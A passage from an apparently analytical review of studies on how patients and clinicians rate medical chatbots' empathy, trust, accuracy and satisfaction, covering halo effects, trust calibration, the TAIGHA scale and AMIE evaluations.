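In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, ratings of quality and trust followed the same pattern as ratings of empathy, as did ratings of how good the answer was and how much the participant would like a doctor to reply that way. One possible reason is a halo effect, in which one strong impression, such as kindness, affects judgements about everything else.

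Participants rated the quality of the information in the chatbot's answers at 3.94 when they thought a chatbot had written it and 4.19 when they thought a physician had, although the information was identical. This is some evidence that they were judging something besides the text, though it is reasonable to trust a statement more when a doctor endorses it.

The experiment cannot prove that empathy caused the higher scores for quality and trust. The chatbot's answers also contained more biomedical information, so they may have deserved a higher quality score. Participants gave all five ratings together on the same scale, so someone who liked an answer may have rated it highly on all five. Nobody checked the answers for accuracy. A direct test would add caring phrases to one of two otherwise identical answers and see whether readers judge that one more correct.

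Raters can separate quality from empathy to some extent. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, the two scores correlated at 0.59 for doctors' answers and 0.32 for ChatGPT's, well below the 1.0 that a complete halo effect would produce. In one case, a runner had hit their head on a metal bar. The doctor listed warning signs and said to rush to an emergency room if any appeared in the next 24 hours. The three raters scored this answer higher than ChatGPT's for quality (4.67 against 4.33) but much lower for empathy (2.33 against 4.67), and all of them preferred ChatGPT's.

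Clinicians had the knowledge to recognise the better information but still chose the other answer, perhaps because it was more empathetic, or because it was longer and more detailed. Patients have less medical knowledge, so a developer who trains a chatbot to sound warmer should not assume its advice has improved because patients rate it as more accurate.

### Why chatbots score well

Length may help explain the preference for ChatGPT. Its answers in the first comparison averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52, and a longer answer has more room for kindness. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of doctors' answers, the preference for ChatGPT fell from 78.6% to 62.0%. Doctors who write more may also take more care, so length alone may not explain the fall.

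In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) asked three chatbots to limit their answers to 125 words, the average length of the physicians' answers. Six cancer and palliative care specialists rated the results.

| | Average words | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.28 |
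| Claude | 198 | 3.62 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed close to the length limit and still scored well above the physicians. Claude's answers were the longest and scored highest, so extra words may raise scores, but most of the gap between chatbots and physicians remained without them. However, in one small study in Howcroft and colleagues' review, full ChatGPT answers to plastic surgery patients seemed more empathic than the staff's, while brief ones did not differ significantly from the staff's.

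The choice of doctors in these comparisons may matter more than the length of their answers. People who answer strangers on Reddit are anonymous volunteers with no continuing responsibility for the patient. Ruben and colleagues warn that these answers probably do not represent how doctors write to their own patients. Some forum doctors did write with care. A 28-year-old who might have a narrowed aorta was terrified after reading that people with the untreated condition live to 35 on average. The doctor wrote "YOU are not a statistic" and explained that the figure came from people who never get treatment. ChatGPT said that outcomes depend on many factors and suggested a mental health professional for the anxiety.

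Only two of the 15 studies in the review used replies that staff wrote to their own patients with access to the patients' records. The internal medicine study favoured the chatbot by 0.48 and the dermatology study favoured the doctors by 0.99, so together they do not support the idea that chatbots have a general advantage over doctors who know the patient.

Doctors also do better when asked to be empathic. Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, wrote three scenarios about patients close to death in intensive care, with 15 questions from patients or relatives. Experienced intensive care doctors answered some questions alone, with instructions to be clear and empathetic. GPT-5 answered with a similar prompt, and other doctors edited its drafts. Thirty doctors and nurses and 15 people from outside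 health care rated every version without knowing its source.

| Median empathy score | Doctor alone | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 draft edited by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and nurses | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Other raters | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

Doctors working alone and GPT-5 did not differ significantly in the main analysis, though a second analysis gave GPT-5 a small advantage among raters from outside health care. GPT-5's answers were the shortest, but adjusting for length barely changed the results. The edited drafts scored clearly highest, but they had gone through two stages of writing. The study did not include doctors editing each other's drafts, so the benefit may have come from revision rather than from AI. Individual raters agreed little about which answers were empathic (an intraclass correlation of about 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), although averaging across many raters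 makes the group scores more stable.

The chatbot answers to Reddit questions differed from the doctors' answers. Ruben and colleagues had 11 students, who did not know AI was involved, grade features of each answer on a three-point scale from "not present" to "very present".

| Feature | Chatbot | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| Structure | 2.04 | 1.29 |
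| Apparent hurry | 1.11 | 2.42 |

The largest difference was in how hurried the answers seemed, at 1.82 standard deviations. Reassurance differed by only 0.44. The coded features explained 62% of the variation in empathy ratings for the physicians' answers but only 22% for the chatbot's, so the coders missed much of what made one chatbot answer seem more caring than another. Burns and colleagues also found a wider range of emotions in chatbots' answers than in physicians' on a telehealth website.

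These results suggest that chatbots write attentive, unhurried prose more reliably than many doctors who answer strangers for free. A doctor with time and clear instructions may well match a chatbot.

### Ratings by patients

Patients have also rated chatbots' empathy, though mostly in answers to other people. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* tested GPT-4 on 100 questions from a German website, asking it to reply as if it were a physician. Both patients and specialists rated its answers as more empathetic than those of the website's expert panel. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, 45 people with cancer also rated chatbots' answers as more empathetic than physicians'. People with cancer can judge from experience how such an answer might feel, but these raters had not asked the questions themselves.

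Empathy scores were much closer in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, in which a panel of patients rated physicians' and a chatbot's replies to messages from people with cancer. For general information, both had a median empathy score of 4, though the physicians' scores tended to be slightly higher. On medical decisions, the panel called the chatbot only "slightly trustworthy" in 42% of ratings, against 5% for the physicians. Patients may therefore trust a chatbot less with medical decisions even if it does about as well as a doctor on routine questions.

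Clinicians' ratings are an uncertain substitute for patients' ratings. Howcroft and colleagues describe a study in which patients and rheumatologists rated the empathy of answers to lupus questions from 0 to 10. In English, patients scored GPT-4's answers 1.32 points higher than rheumatologists' answers, while rheumatologist raters saw almost no difference (0.13). In Chinese, rheumatologist raters saw a significant difference (0.48), but patients did not (0.18).

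People who have used chatbots for their own illness may also report a lack of empathy that blind comparisons miss. Cancer survivors interviewed for *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors’ Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools* complained of this, and found answers from the internet colder than talking to a health professional. They were comparing a chatbot with a conversation, whereas the people who rated answers to Reddit questions saw only written text.

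Spoken consultations are a harder test of a chatbot's empathy, because tone, pauses and body language all carry meaning. Howcroft and colleagues found no study comparing voice-enabled chatbots with health professionals in which raters judged empathy from speech. In the closest study, at an outpatient reception, patients heard the chatbot's text as speech, but the raters read transcripts. Asking people about their own live conversation is feasible. In *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews*, interviewees completed a Swedish version of CARE, and a trial of voice chatbots could ask patients to do the same after a telephone appointment.

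### Effects on health

Howcroft and colleagues cite evidence that empathy from human clinicians improves patients' quality of life and satisfaction, and reduces pain and psychological distress. The chatbot studies they pooled compared ratings of text and did not track whether patients felt better or recovered sooner. The reviewers think the difference in ratings is large enough to matter clinically, but acknowledge that its effect on patients' health is uncertain.

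The benefits of empathy may not carry over from doctors to chatbots. An empathic doctor can ask another question, examine the patient and arrange a follow-up appointment, and these actions may account for part of the improvement. A patient who feels comfortable may also mention a symptom they would otherwise have withheld, but this helps only if the doctor or chatbot recognises that the symptom is important.

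In a trial, researchers could give patients the same medical advice with or without caring language, then measure their anxiety and pain. They would also need to record whether patients sought the care they needed. The man with chest pressure was less anxious after his chatbot's sympathetic reply, so a trial that measured only anxiety would have counted his case as a success.

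## Measuring trust

Studies often use the word "trust" both for believing a chatbot's answer and for acting on it, though a patient can do either without the other. For example, a patient may act on an answer they don't much trust because no doctor is available.

Stated trust is how far people say they trust an answer. Willingness to follow is whether they say they would act on it. Reliance is a change in what they decide or do because of it. The man with chest pressure trusted his chatbot and was willing to follow it, but he may not have relied on it, because he already thought he had pulled a muscle and might have stayed at home anyway. Trustworthiness is a property of the chatbot and depends on how often its advice is right and how serious its mistakes are, whatever the man thinks of it.

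The German triage trial could detect reliance because participants chose what to do both before and after seeing the advice. Most of those who saw ChatGPT's advice kept their first choice, but some may have trusted the advice and already agreed with it. Researchers can therefore tell whether advice changes people's choices only by looking at those who first chose something different.

### When more trust is worse

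A higher trust score is good news only if the extra trust goes to correct advice. Trust that is high when advice is right and low when it is wrong is called calibrated trust. One way to measure it is the calibration gap:

calibration gap = P(follow | correct) − P(follow | wrong)

The gap is the proportion of correct advice that people follow minus the proportion of wrong advice that they follow. It is 1 when people follow all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice, and 0 when they follow both at the same rate.

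Suppose a chatbot is right 85% of the time, and its developer redesigns it to sound more assured. The advice itself stays the same. These figures are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice that patients follow | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice that patients follow | 30% | 60% |
| Calibration gap | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| All advice that patients follow | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| Consultations in which patients follow wrong advice | 4.5% | 9% |

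The overall figure is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.725 before the redesign and 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.855 after it. A developer who tracked only this number would see a clear improvement, although twice as many patients now follow wrong advice.

The redesign also increases how often patients follow correct advice, from 68% to 76.5% of consultations. That is 8.5 more per 100 consultations, compared with 4.5 more in which patients follow wrong advice. The change is worthwhile only if the average harm from following wrong advice is less than about 1.9 times the average benefit from following correct advice (8.5 ÷ 4.5). That might be true of advice about dry skin, but it is very unlikely for chest pain.

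The calibration gap needs to be read alongside the chatbot's accuracy. If the redesigned chatbot were right 95% of the time, patients would follow wrong advice in 3% of consultations, fewer than before the redesign, even though the gap would still be only 0.30. The gap also counts trivial and fatal mistakes equally. It can be measured only on cases where the right answer is known, and a survey of ordinary users doesn't provide such cases.

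### The TAIGHA scale

In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) introduce a questionnaire that measures a person's trust in one particular piece of advice. They argue that most older scales instead measure perceived trustworthiness, meaning what people believe about the system. For example, the widely used Trust in Automated Systems Survey includes an item on whether the system "behaves in an underhanded manner", which someone asking about a rash has no way of knowing.

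TAIGHA has ten statements, which people rate from 1 to 5. Five are about trust and five about distrust, and each set covers both beliefs and feelings. The short form, TAIGHA-S, uses four of them:

| | Belief | Feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | "I believe the AI's advice will help me make good health decisions." | "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice." |
| Distrust | "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks." | "I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account." |

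Trust and distrust have separate scores because a patient may expect advice to help and still worry about its risks. A statistical model with two factors fitted the answers better than a model with one. But the two scores correlated at −0.79, so most people who scored high on one scored low on the other.

GPT-4.1 wrote the first 60 candidate statements from the researchers' definitions. Software removed statements that were too similar or did not group consistently with the others, which left 28. Ten experts then judged how relevant these were, and the researchers kept the ten statements that at least nine experts approved. Thirty members of the public checked that the wording was clear.

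For the main test, 385 adults in the UK followed the same steps as in the German triage trial, with advice from OpenAI's o3 model, and then completed the questionnaire. Internal consistency was very high, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for trust and 0.93 for distrust. The short subscales correlated at 0.96 with the full ones, so asking four questions loses little information. Consistency was high partly because the statements are close in meaning, and Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that the scale covers a narrow range of what trust can involve.

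In the 146 cases where the person's first choice differed from the AI's, trust scores correlated at 0.35 with switching to the AI's recommendation, compared with 0.24 for the older survey and 0.07 for a questionnaire about trusting technology in general. A correlation of 0.35 explains about 12% of the variation in who switched, so even a good trust questionnaire is a weak substitute for watching what people do. The advantage over the older survey is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.20 to 0.49 and 0.09 to 0.39).

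The researchers counted a switch to the AI's recommendation as reliance even when the recommendation was wrong. Their validation so far supports TAIGHA as a measure of trust, but does not show that people's trust is calibrated. To test that, a researcher could give the questionnaire after both correct and wrong advice and compare the scores.

Each participant saw only one piece of advice, so the study cannot show how trust changes after a chatbot has been wrong. Average scores on the trust statements were already between 3.55 and 3.78, which may make high trust harder to distinguish from very high trust.

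### Errors people miss

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that people trusted weak AI answers almost as much as good ones (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024). *NEJM AI* published the work in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The team took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. Four physicians assessed the AI answers, and the team then classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

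In the main comparison, 96 people imagined being the patient and each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Answer | Trustworthy (1–5) | Would follow (1–5) | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 4.00 | 95% |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 3.85 | 87% |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 3.68 | 81% |

People trusted the high-accuracy answers significantly more than the doctors' answers. Trust in the low-accuracy answers did not differ significantly from trust in the doctors' answers, although the paper sometimes describes the low-accuracy answers as more trusted. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

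The doctors' answers set an undemanding standard. Like the Reddit replies, they came from volunteers, and the psychology news site PsyPost points out that these volunteers may not have given their best answers. One reply, about taping an athlete's fingers, is full of typing errors.

The "low accuracy" label also includes answers without clear mistakes. Each physician answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether an answer was accurate, and one "yes" with three "maybes" was enough for the label. Three of these physicians later also rated the doctors' answers, knowing which answers came from AI, and scored the AI's lower for accuracy. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. Some answers may therefore have received the label partly because the physicians knew AI had written them.

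Even so, the examples show how easily a reader could miss a problem. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". That sounds suitably cautious, and a patient would already need to know the doctor's explanation to see what was wrong with it.

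### Errors people notice

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found a much larger difference in trust between right and wrong advice. They showed 115 people, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about five common problems, ten of them accurate and five inaccurate. Inaccuracy lowered trust by about 2 points on a seven-point scale. They call this outcome trust, although the statements they describe cover accuracy, the chatbot's confidence, following the advice and seeking a second opinion.

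Averaged across the answers, willingness to follow the advice was 5.1 when it was accurate and 3.1 when it was inaccurate. This gap is about a third of the scale's range, whereas the gap between high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers in the study by Shekar and colleagues was only about 4% of the range.

The most likely explanation is that the errors were easier to see. Denecke and Gabarron had asked an AI service to write inaccurate answers on purpose, and some of the results were crude. One told a user to ignore recurring heartburn because "Heartburn is never dangerous." Another said that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and suggested rest and water. More than three times as many people believed the advice about the headache:

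| Inaccurate advice about | Tone | Thought it accurate | Thought it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | Confident | 11.3% | 76.5% |
| A child's fever | Confident | 17.4% | 71.3% |
| A rash | Confident | 21.7% | 58.3% |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 27.0% | 41.7% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | Tentative | 35.7% | 41.7% |

Fewer than half of the participants recognised the wrong advice about chest pain. This does not support the paper's suggestion that people detect false reassurance more easily for conditions that, like chest pain, are widely known to be dangerous. Participants were least likely to reject the two wrong answers that had a tentative tone. Five answers are too few to separate the effect of tone from that of topic, but developers should not assume that adding "probably" to an answer will protect patients, because it may make a mistake sound more reasonable.

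Participants also rated how confident each answer sounded, but their ratings did not depend much on the intended tone. The five inaccurate answers scored between 3.9 and 4.3, and the ten accurate ones between 4.8 and 5.8, whether they were worded confidently or tentatively. Participants may have been rating how convincing they found the advice, much as ratings of quality and empathy can rise together.

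Disclaimers such as "This advice is not a substitute for professional medical opinion" were no more dependable. Depending on the answer, about 50% to 89% of people said they would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, and about 41% to 88% when there wasn't. The 89% was for the heartburn advice, which most people had already recognised as wrong. The study cannot show how much any particular disclaimer helps, because the wording varied and nobody saw the same answer with and without one.

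The design has other weaknesses. The researchers decided which answers were accurate without having a clinician check them. Everyone saw the answers in the same order, so an obvious early mistake could have made people more suspicious of later answers.

### Advice that sounds right

People who cannot check advice may judge it by whether it fits what they already believe. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) tested this with 1,502 US adults in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. They published their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Each participant read advice attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

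In one scenario, a person with chest discomfort asked whether to go to the emergency room. Some participants read the intuitive advice, which was to go at once. Others read the counterintuitive advice, which was to manage acid reflux because the person's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The researchers treated both versions as accurate. In a scenario about eggs and cholesterol, the intuitive advice was to eat less saturated fat, and the counterintuitive advice endorsed full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates.

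Across both scenarios, intuitive advice averaged 3.46 out of 5 for credibility and counterintuitive advice 3.12. The difference was 0.48 points for chest discomfort and 0.20 for diet. Participants were also less inclined to say the person should follow the counterintuitive advice, especially about chest discomfort.

Readers who cannot check the reasoning are sensible to be wary of reassurance about chest symptoms. But this wariness did not help participants tell right advice from wrong here, because none of the advice was meant to be wrong. The same instinct could have misled the man with chest pressure, because the wrong answer seemed intuitive to him. This is one reason users can come to trust a chatbot that agrees with them more than they should.

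The supposed source affected credibility about as much as intuitiveness did. Ratings averaged 3.53 for advice attributed to the nurse, 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse. This fits the earlier finding that people rate the same text more highly when they think a physician wrote it. The loss of credibility for counterintuitive advice did not differ significantly when the advice was labelled as AI. A label that lowers trust in all advice by the same amount may make patients more cautious, but it does not help them tell good advice from bad.

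Shekar and colleagues found a different pattern when they assigned author labels at random. Labelling AI answers as a doctor's raised trust in high-accuracy answers but had no significant effect on trust in low-accuracy ones. Landrum and colleagues did not test clearly wrong advice, so their experiment cannot show whether labels affect how well trust matches accuracy.

A chatbot's average trust score also depends partly on who answers the survey. To measure scepticism of medicine, Landrum and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do." More sceptical participants tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse as less benevolent (−0.13), though both correlations were weak.

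### Treatment decisions

Patients can also trust a chatbot less on a subject where it is more accurate. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* used 4,257 written consultations from 17 oncologists in China, divided into education, such as explaining a scan report, and decisions, such as planning treatment. Twenty people having cancer treatment rated unlabelled replies by GPT-4 and by the oncologists. Three other oncologists judged accuracy.

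| Replies | Patients: at least moderately trustworthy | Patients: at least moderately complete | Oncologists: fully accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education: GPT-4 | 77.6% | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| Education: oncologists | 77.5% | 84.3% | 95.1% |
| Decisions: GPT-4 | 50.7% | 64.7% | 96.9% |
| Decisions: oncologists | 93.3% | 88.1% | 98.0% |

GPT-4's replies about decisions scored higher for accuracy than its replies about education, but patients trusted them far less. Trust in the oncologists' replies was about 16 percentage points higher for decisions than for education.

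Patients' ratings of completeness suggest a possible explanation. Many of the oncologists already knew the patients they were writing to, who often left their medical history out of their messages. GPT-4 had only what the patient had written and could not ask for more, so its advice could be medically correct but too general to help someone choose a treatment. The researchers had also deleted its disclaimers and recommendations to seek professional advice, to avoid revealing the source, and this may have made the replies about decisions less useful.

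Some distrust of GPT-4 was justified. When a patient with a history of breast cancer reported persistent back pain, GPT-4 attributed it to muscles or bones without considering that the cancer might have spread. About 2.9% of its replies about decisions contained errors that could affect the patient's health, compared with 1.5% of the oncologists'. This difference is much smaller than the difference in trust. Patients who acted on their ratings would have avoided some mistakes but also rejected much accurate advice.

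### Older and newer models

The model's age alone does not explain these results. People readily trusted the low-accuracy answers from GPT-3, the oldest model in these studies, but the cancer patients were wary of GPT-4's replies about treatment. The studies also differed in their participants, questions and standards of accuracy.

Newer models may still change the problem, because they are likely to make fewer crude mistakes. A current chatbot meant to answer correctly is unlikely to produce a claim that heartburn is never dangerous. Its remaining errors may look more like the advice about eye strain or a pulled muscle, with a plausible cause and sensible-sounding steps but no warning. Total harm could then fall even as patients got worse at spotting the remaining errors.

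None of these studies tested that possibility. A researcher could do so by collecting real mistakes made by a current model and mixing them with its correct answers to similar questions. Clinicians who did not know the source of the answers would need to judge them first. Participants would then make a decision before and after reading each answer. Reporting separately how often they followed the correct and the wrong advice would show whether a rise in trust had helped them.

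## Overall satisfaction and its relation to clinical quality

A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot usually wants a single number to compare, typically overall satisfaction. Whether that score helps depends on what it includes and whether it is higher when the medical advice is better.

### What goes into the score

Huang and colleagues tried to work out what people respond to when they give an overall score. They took 40 questions about childhood infections, checked by medical experts at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, and had GPT-4o answer each one in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. The 191 caregivers scored the answers from 1 to 5 for overall satisfaction and for the eight qualities on the form, which gave 1,146 sets of ratings.

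Before reading any answers, the caregivers rated how important each quality was to them. More than 80% placed accuracy and credibility in the top two levels of importance. Empathy ranked last, and nearly half rated its importance as low or very low.

The researchers then used ordinal regression to see which qualities went with higher satisfaction. An ordinary average assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5, which may not be true of satisfaction. Ordinal regression uses only the order of the scores. For each cut-off *k* on the scale, it estimates the odds that a caregiver's score is above *k*:

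log odds (satisfaction above *k*) = β₁ × usefulness + β₂ × thoroughness + … + β₈ × clarity + *u* − θ*ₖ*

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 40% chance means odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. Each β is the weight given to one quality. The odds ratio, *e* to the power β, is the number that multiplies the odds when that quality's score rises by one point and the other seven stay the same. θ*ₖ* measures how hard it is to get above the cut-off, and *u* accounts for how generous or strict each caregiver's ratings are, and for differences between questions and between answers.

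If a caregiver has a 40% chance of giving a high overall score, the odds are 0.67. A one-point rise in empathy, with an odds ratio of 1.48, raises the odds to 0.99, or a probability of about 50%. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for each quality.

| Quality | Odds ratio per point (95% confidence interval) | A 40% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 (1.95–3.27) | 63% |
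| Thoroughness | 2.15 (1.69–2.73) | 59% |
| Accuracy, as perceived | 1.81 (1.38–2.36) | 55% |
| Readability or style | 1.75 (1.43–2.13) | 54% |
| Credibility | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) | 50% |
| Empathy or warmth | 1.48 (1.27–1.72) | 50% |
| Clarity | 1.45 (1.14–1.86) | 49% |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.05 (0.82–1.33) | 41% |

Only comprehensiveness had no significant effect. The exact ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because the intervals for usefulness and accuracy overlap. Still, style and warmth were clearly associated with satisfaction among people who had said beforehand that they cared little about either.

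The form asked caregivers how satisfied they were with an answer's empathy, and some who wanted a neutral tone gave the most effusive answers low marks. The odds ratio in the table therefore relates overall satisfaction to liking an answer's tone, whatever that tone was. It doesn't show that adding caring phrases would raise satisfaction by the same amount. Caregivers disagreed more about empathy than about any other quality. Eighteen rejected displays of empathy from AI altogether, and some of them said such displays made them doubt the information.

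The result for comprehensiveness has two plausible explanations. Comprehensiveness means how many topics an answer covers and thoroughness means how deeply it covers them, so an effect of both may have appeared in the model as an effect of thoroughness alone. Caregivers may also have disliked long answers. Excessive length was their most common complaint, in 120 of 415 negative comments, but lack of detail was close behind with 116. When the researchers read the complaints about detail more closely, they found that people mostly wanted specifics: what to do next, where the information came from and the reasoning behind the advice.

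Each caregiver gave all nine scores for an answer, so a halo effect could account for part of every odds ratio. If a good general impression raised all eight quality ratings by one point, the combined odds ratio would be about 59, and the 40% chance would rise to about 98%. The study can show which ratings go together, but finding out what causes satisfaction would require an experiment that changes one quality at a time.

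Most importantly, the model includes no clinician's assessment of the answers, since "accuracy" here means only perceived accuracy. Usefulness, the strongest predictor, has the same limitation. The form's examples of usefulness include suggesting actions and indicating urgency. The man with chest pressure got both, so he would have had good reason to rate the answer as useful.

### Two scores for the same conversation

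Testing whether satisfaction rises with clinical quality requires a patient's score and a clinician's score for the same conversation. Tan and colleagues collected both in their visit-preparation study. They randomly assigned people to a plain chatbot or to one of two versions of a preparation tool, one of which gave shorter replies. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their hidden instructions. The analysis covered 802 adults.

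On average, patients and clinicians both favoured the tool over the plain chatbot, with patient satisfaction at 74.0% for the tool and 62.0% for the chatbot. Safety did not differ significantly. Clinicians gave a favourable safety score to every step in 93.7% of the tool's conversations and 96.4% of the plain chatbot's.

The researchers then calculated a rank correlation between each of the five survey questions and each clinical score, to test whether the conversations that patients rated higher were also the ones that clinicians rated higher. Nearly all the coefficients fell between −0.3 and 0.3, and none was significant. Tan and colleagues reasonably conclude that satisfaction is "not a proxy for clinical quality". They also describe the two as "independent dimensions", but the evidence does not show that.

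The researchers tested whether each correlation was stronger than 0.30, not whether it differed from zero. Whether a correlation differs significantly from zero depends on how many conversations had both scores, which the account of the analysis does not give. The number cannot exceed 272, because clinicians reviewed only that many conversations. If those patients answered the survey at the same rate as everyone else, about 145 conversations had both scores. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians reviewed only completed conversations, and people who finish a conversation are more likely to fill in a survey about it.

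With 150 pairs, a coefficient would need to reach about 0.42 to be significantly greater than 0.30, and the correction for testing many pairs raises that threshold. A coefficient of 0.35 would have failed the test, even though it would be clearly different from zero.

The clinicians' scores also varied too little to show much about safety. Every conversation got a 5 for the written summaries, so a correlation could not be calculated. Only about 15 of the 272 reviewed conversations had a safety score below 4 at any step, and some of those patients will not have answered the survey.

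Imprecise measurement weakens correlations too. A standard formula in test theory gives the expected size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If a single survey question had a reliability of 0.4 and a single clinician's score had one of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.22. These reliabilities are assumptions, but the study did use single questions and one clinician per conversation.

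The results make a strong link between patients' and clinicians' scores very unlikely. If the true correlation were 0.6, coefficients below 0.3 would almost never appear in a sample of this size. A patient's rating is therefore likely to be a poor guide to the clinical quality of an individual conversation.

### Why averages can agree when individual scores do not

Patients and clinicians both favoured the preparation tool, even though their scores for individual conversations were barely related. The tool's instructions changed every conversation, and each group could value the changes for its own reasons. Within one version of the tool, a patient's score may depend more on mood, expectations or how worrying the illness is.

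Average satisfaction can help a developer choose between two designs but still fail to reveal a safety problem that affects few people. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous, and every patient who gets one notices and gives it a 1 instead of a 5, the average falls by only 0.08 points (0.02 × 4). If individual scores have a standard deviation of one point, a trial would need about 2,450 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Real patients would miss some dangerous answers, so the difference would be even smaller.

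Tan and colleagues found that five of the tool's 189 reviewed conversations had top marks for comprehensiveness and fit with the patient's circumstances but fell short on safety or appropriateness. All five came from the version with shorter replies, though that could be chance. Five conversations are too few to show how patients felt about them. The two versions had similar satisfaction scores, so the scores alone would have given no reason to look for these conversations.

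*AIPatient Arena* offers a view of the same problem without patient ratings. Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AIPatient Arena*, built simulated patients from hospital records and had 12 language models interview them, explain their conclusions and make a diagnosis. An AI judge then deducted points for specified failures, such as not asking about past illnesses. Each model in this table had the highest score of the 12 in one column:

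| Model | Clarity of explanation | Coverage of patient's information | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.72 | 2.08 | 2.73 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 4.44 | 3.02 | 2.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.46 | 2.48 | 3.55 |

DeepSeek-V3 gave the clearest explanations and collected the least information. Across all the models' consultations, no two of the eight qualities correlated above 0.13. As with the correlations in the visit-preparation study, there is reason for caution about this figure, because scores for interviewing skill were close to the maximum and varied little. The records also came from intensive care, where patients are much sicker than most people who consult a chatbot. Even so, a patient can easily follow a clear explanation of a conclusion based on half the relevant facts, and will have trouble noticing which questions the chatbot never asked.

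### When patients and doctors prefer the same system

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), patient actors consulted either AMIE or a primary care doctor and then rated the consultation. Specialist physicians rated the conversations, diagnoses and treatment plans. The actors rated AMIE significantly higher than the doctors on 24 of 26 questions, and the specialists did so on 28 of 32.

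This is good evidence that satisfaction and clinical quality can rise together. But the counts overstate how detailed the agreement is, because one favourable impression could raise an actor's answers to most of the 26 questions. They also compare averages for AMIE and the doctors, so they don't show whether the actors could distinguish AMIE's better consultations from its worse ones.

A newer version of AMIE holds live video consultations. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested it against ten primary care doctors in 100 scenarios played by 15 actors. Other doctors scored the consultations using general criteria and a 20-point checklist written for each scenario, and rated AMIE as good as or better than the primary care doctors at history-taking, diagnosis, management and physical examination.

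The actors were more divided than in the 2024 text study, where actors had favoured AMIE on nearly every question. This time they preferred the way AMIE assessed and explained their conditions, but preferred the human doctors for rapport and partnership. The doctors had switched their cameras off because AMIE had no face to show, so the actors could not see them nod or smile. Typing may have put the doctors in the text study at a disadvantage, but the model and the scenarios had also changed, which could also explain the difference. A single satisfaction score would have hidden that the actors preferred AMIE for some things and the doctors for others.

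Agreement between patients and professionals is also weaker evidence of clinical quality when both have judged how an answer reads. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists read answers to real questions from an online forum. Therapists had written half of the answers and chatbots the other half, and no participant knew in advance that AI was involved. Both groups rated the chatbots' answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive. But the therapists were reluctant to recommend chatbots for anything beyond general information, often because they worried about incorrect or harmful content, and 74% of participants said they would rather go to a human therapist if they needed support themselves.

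### Real patients in a clinic

Actors follow a script and know that their own health doesn't depend on the advice. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with patients who had booked urgent care appointments at a clinic in Boston. One hundred patients completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before their visit, and the analysis covered the 98 who then saw a clinician there. Eight weeks later, doctors reviewed the medical records to establish each patient's final diagnosis.

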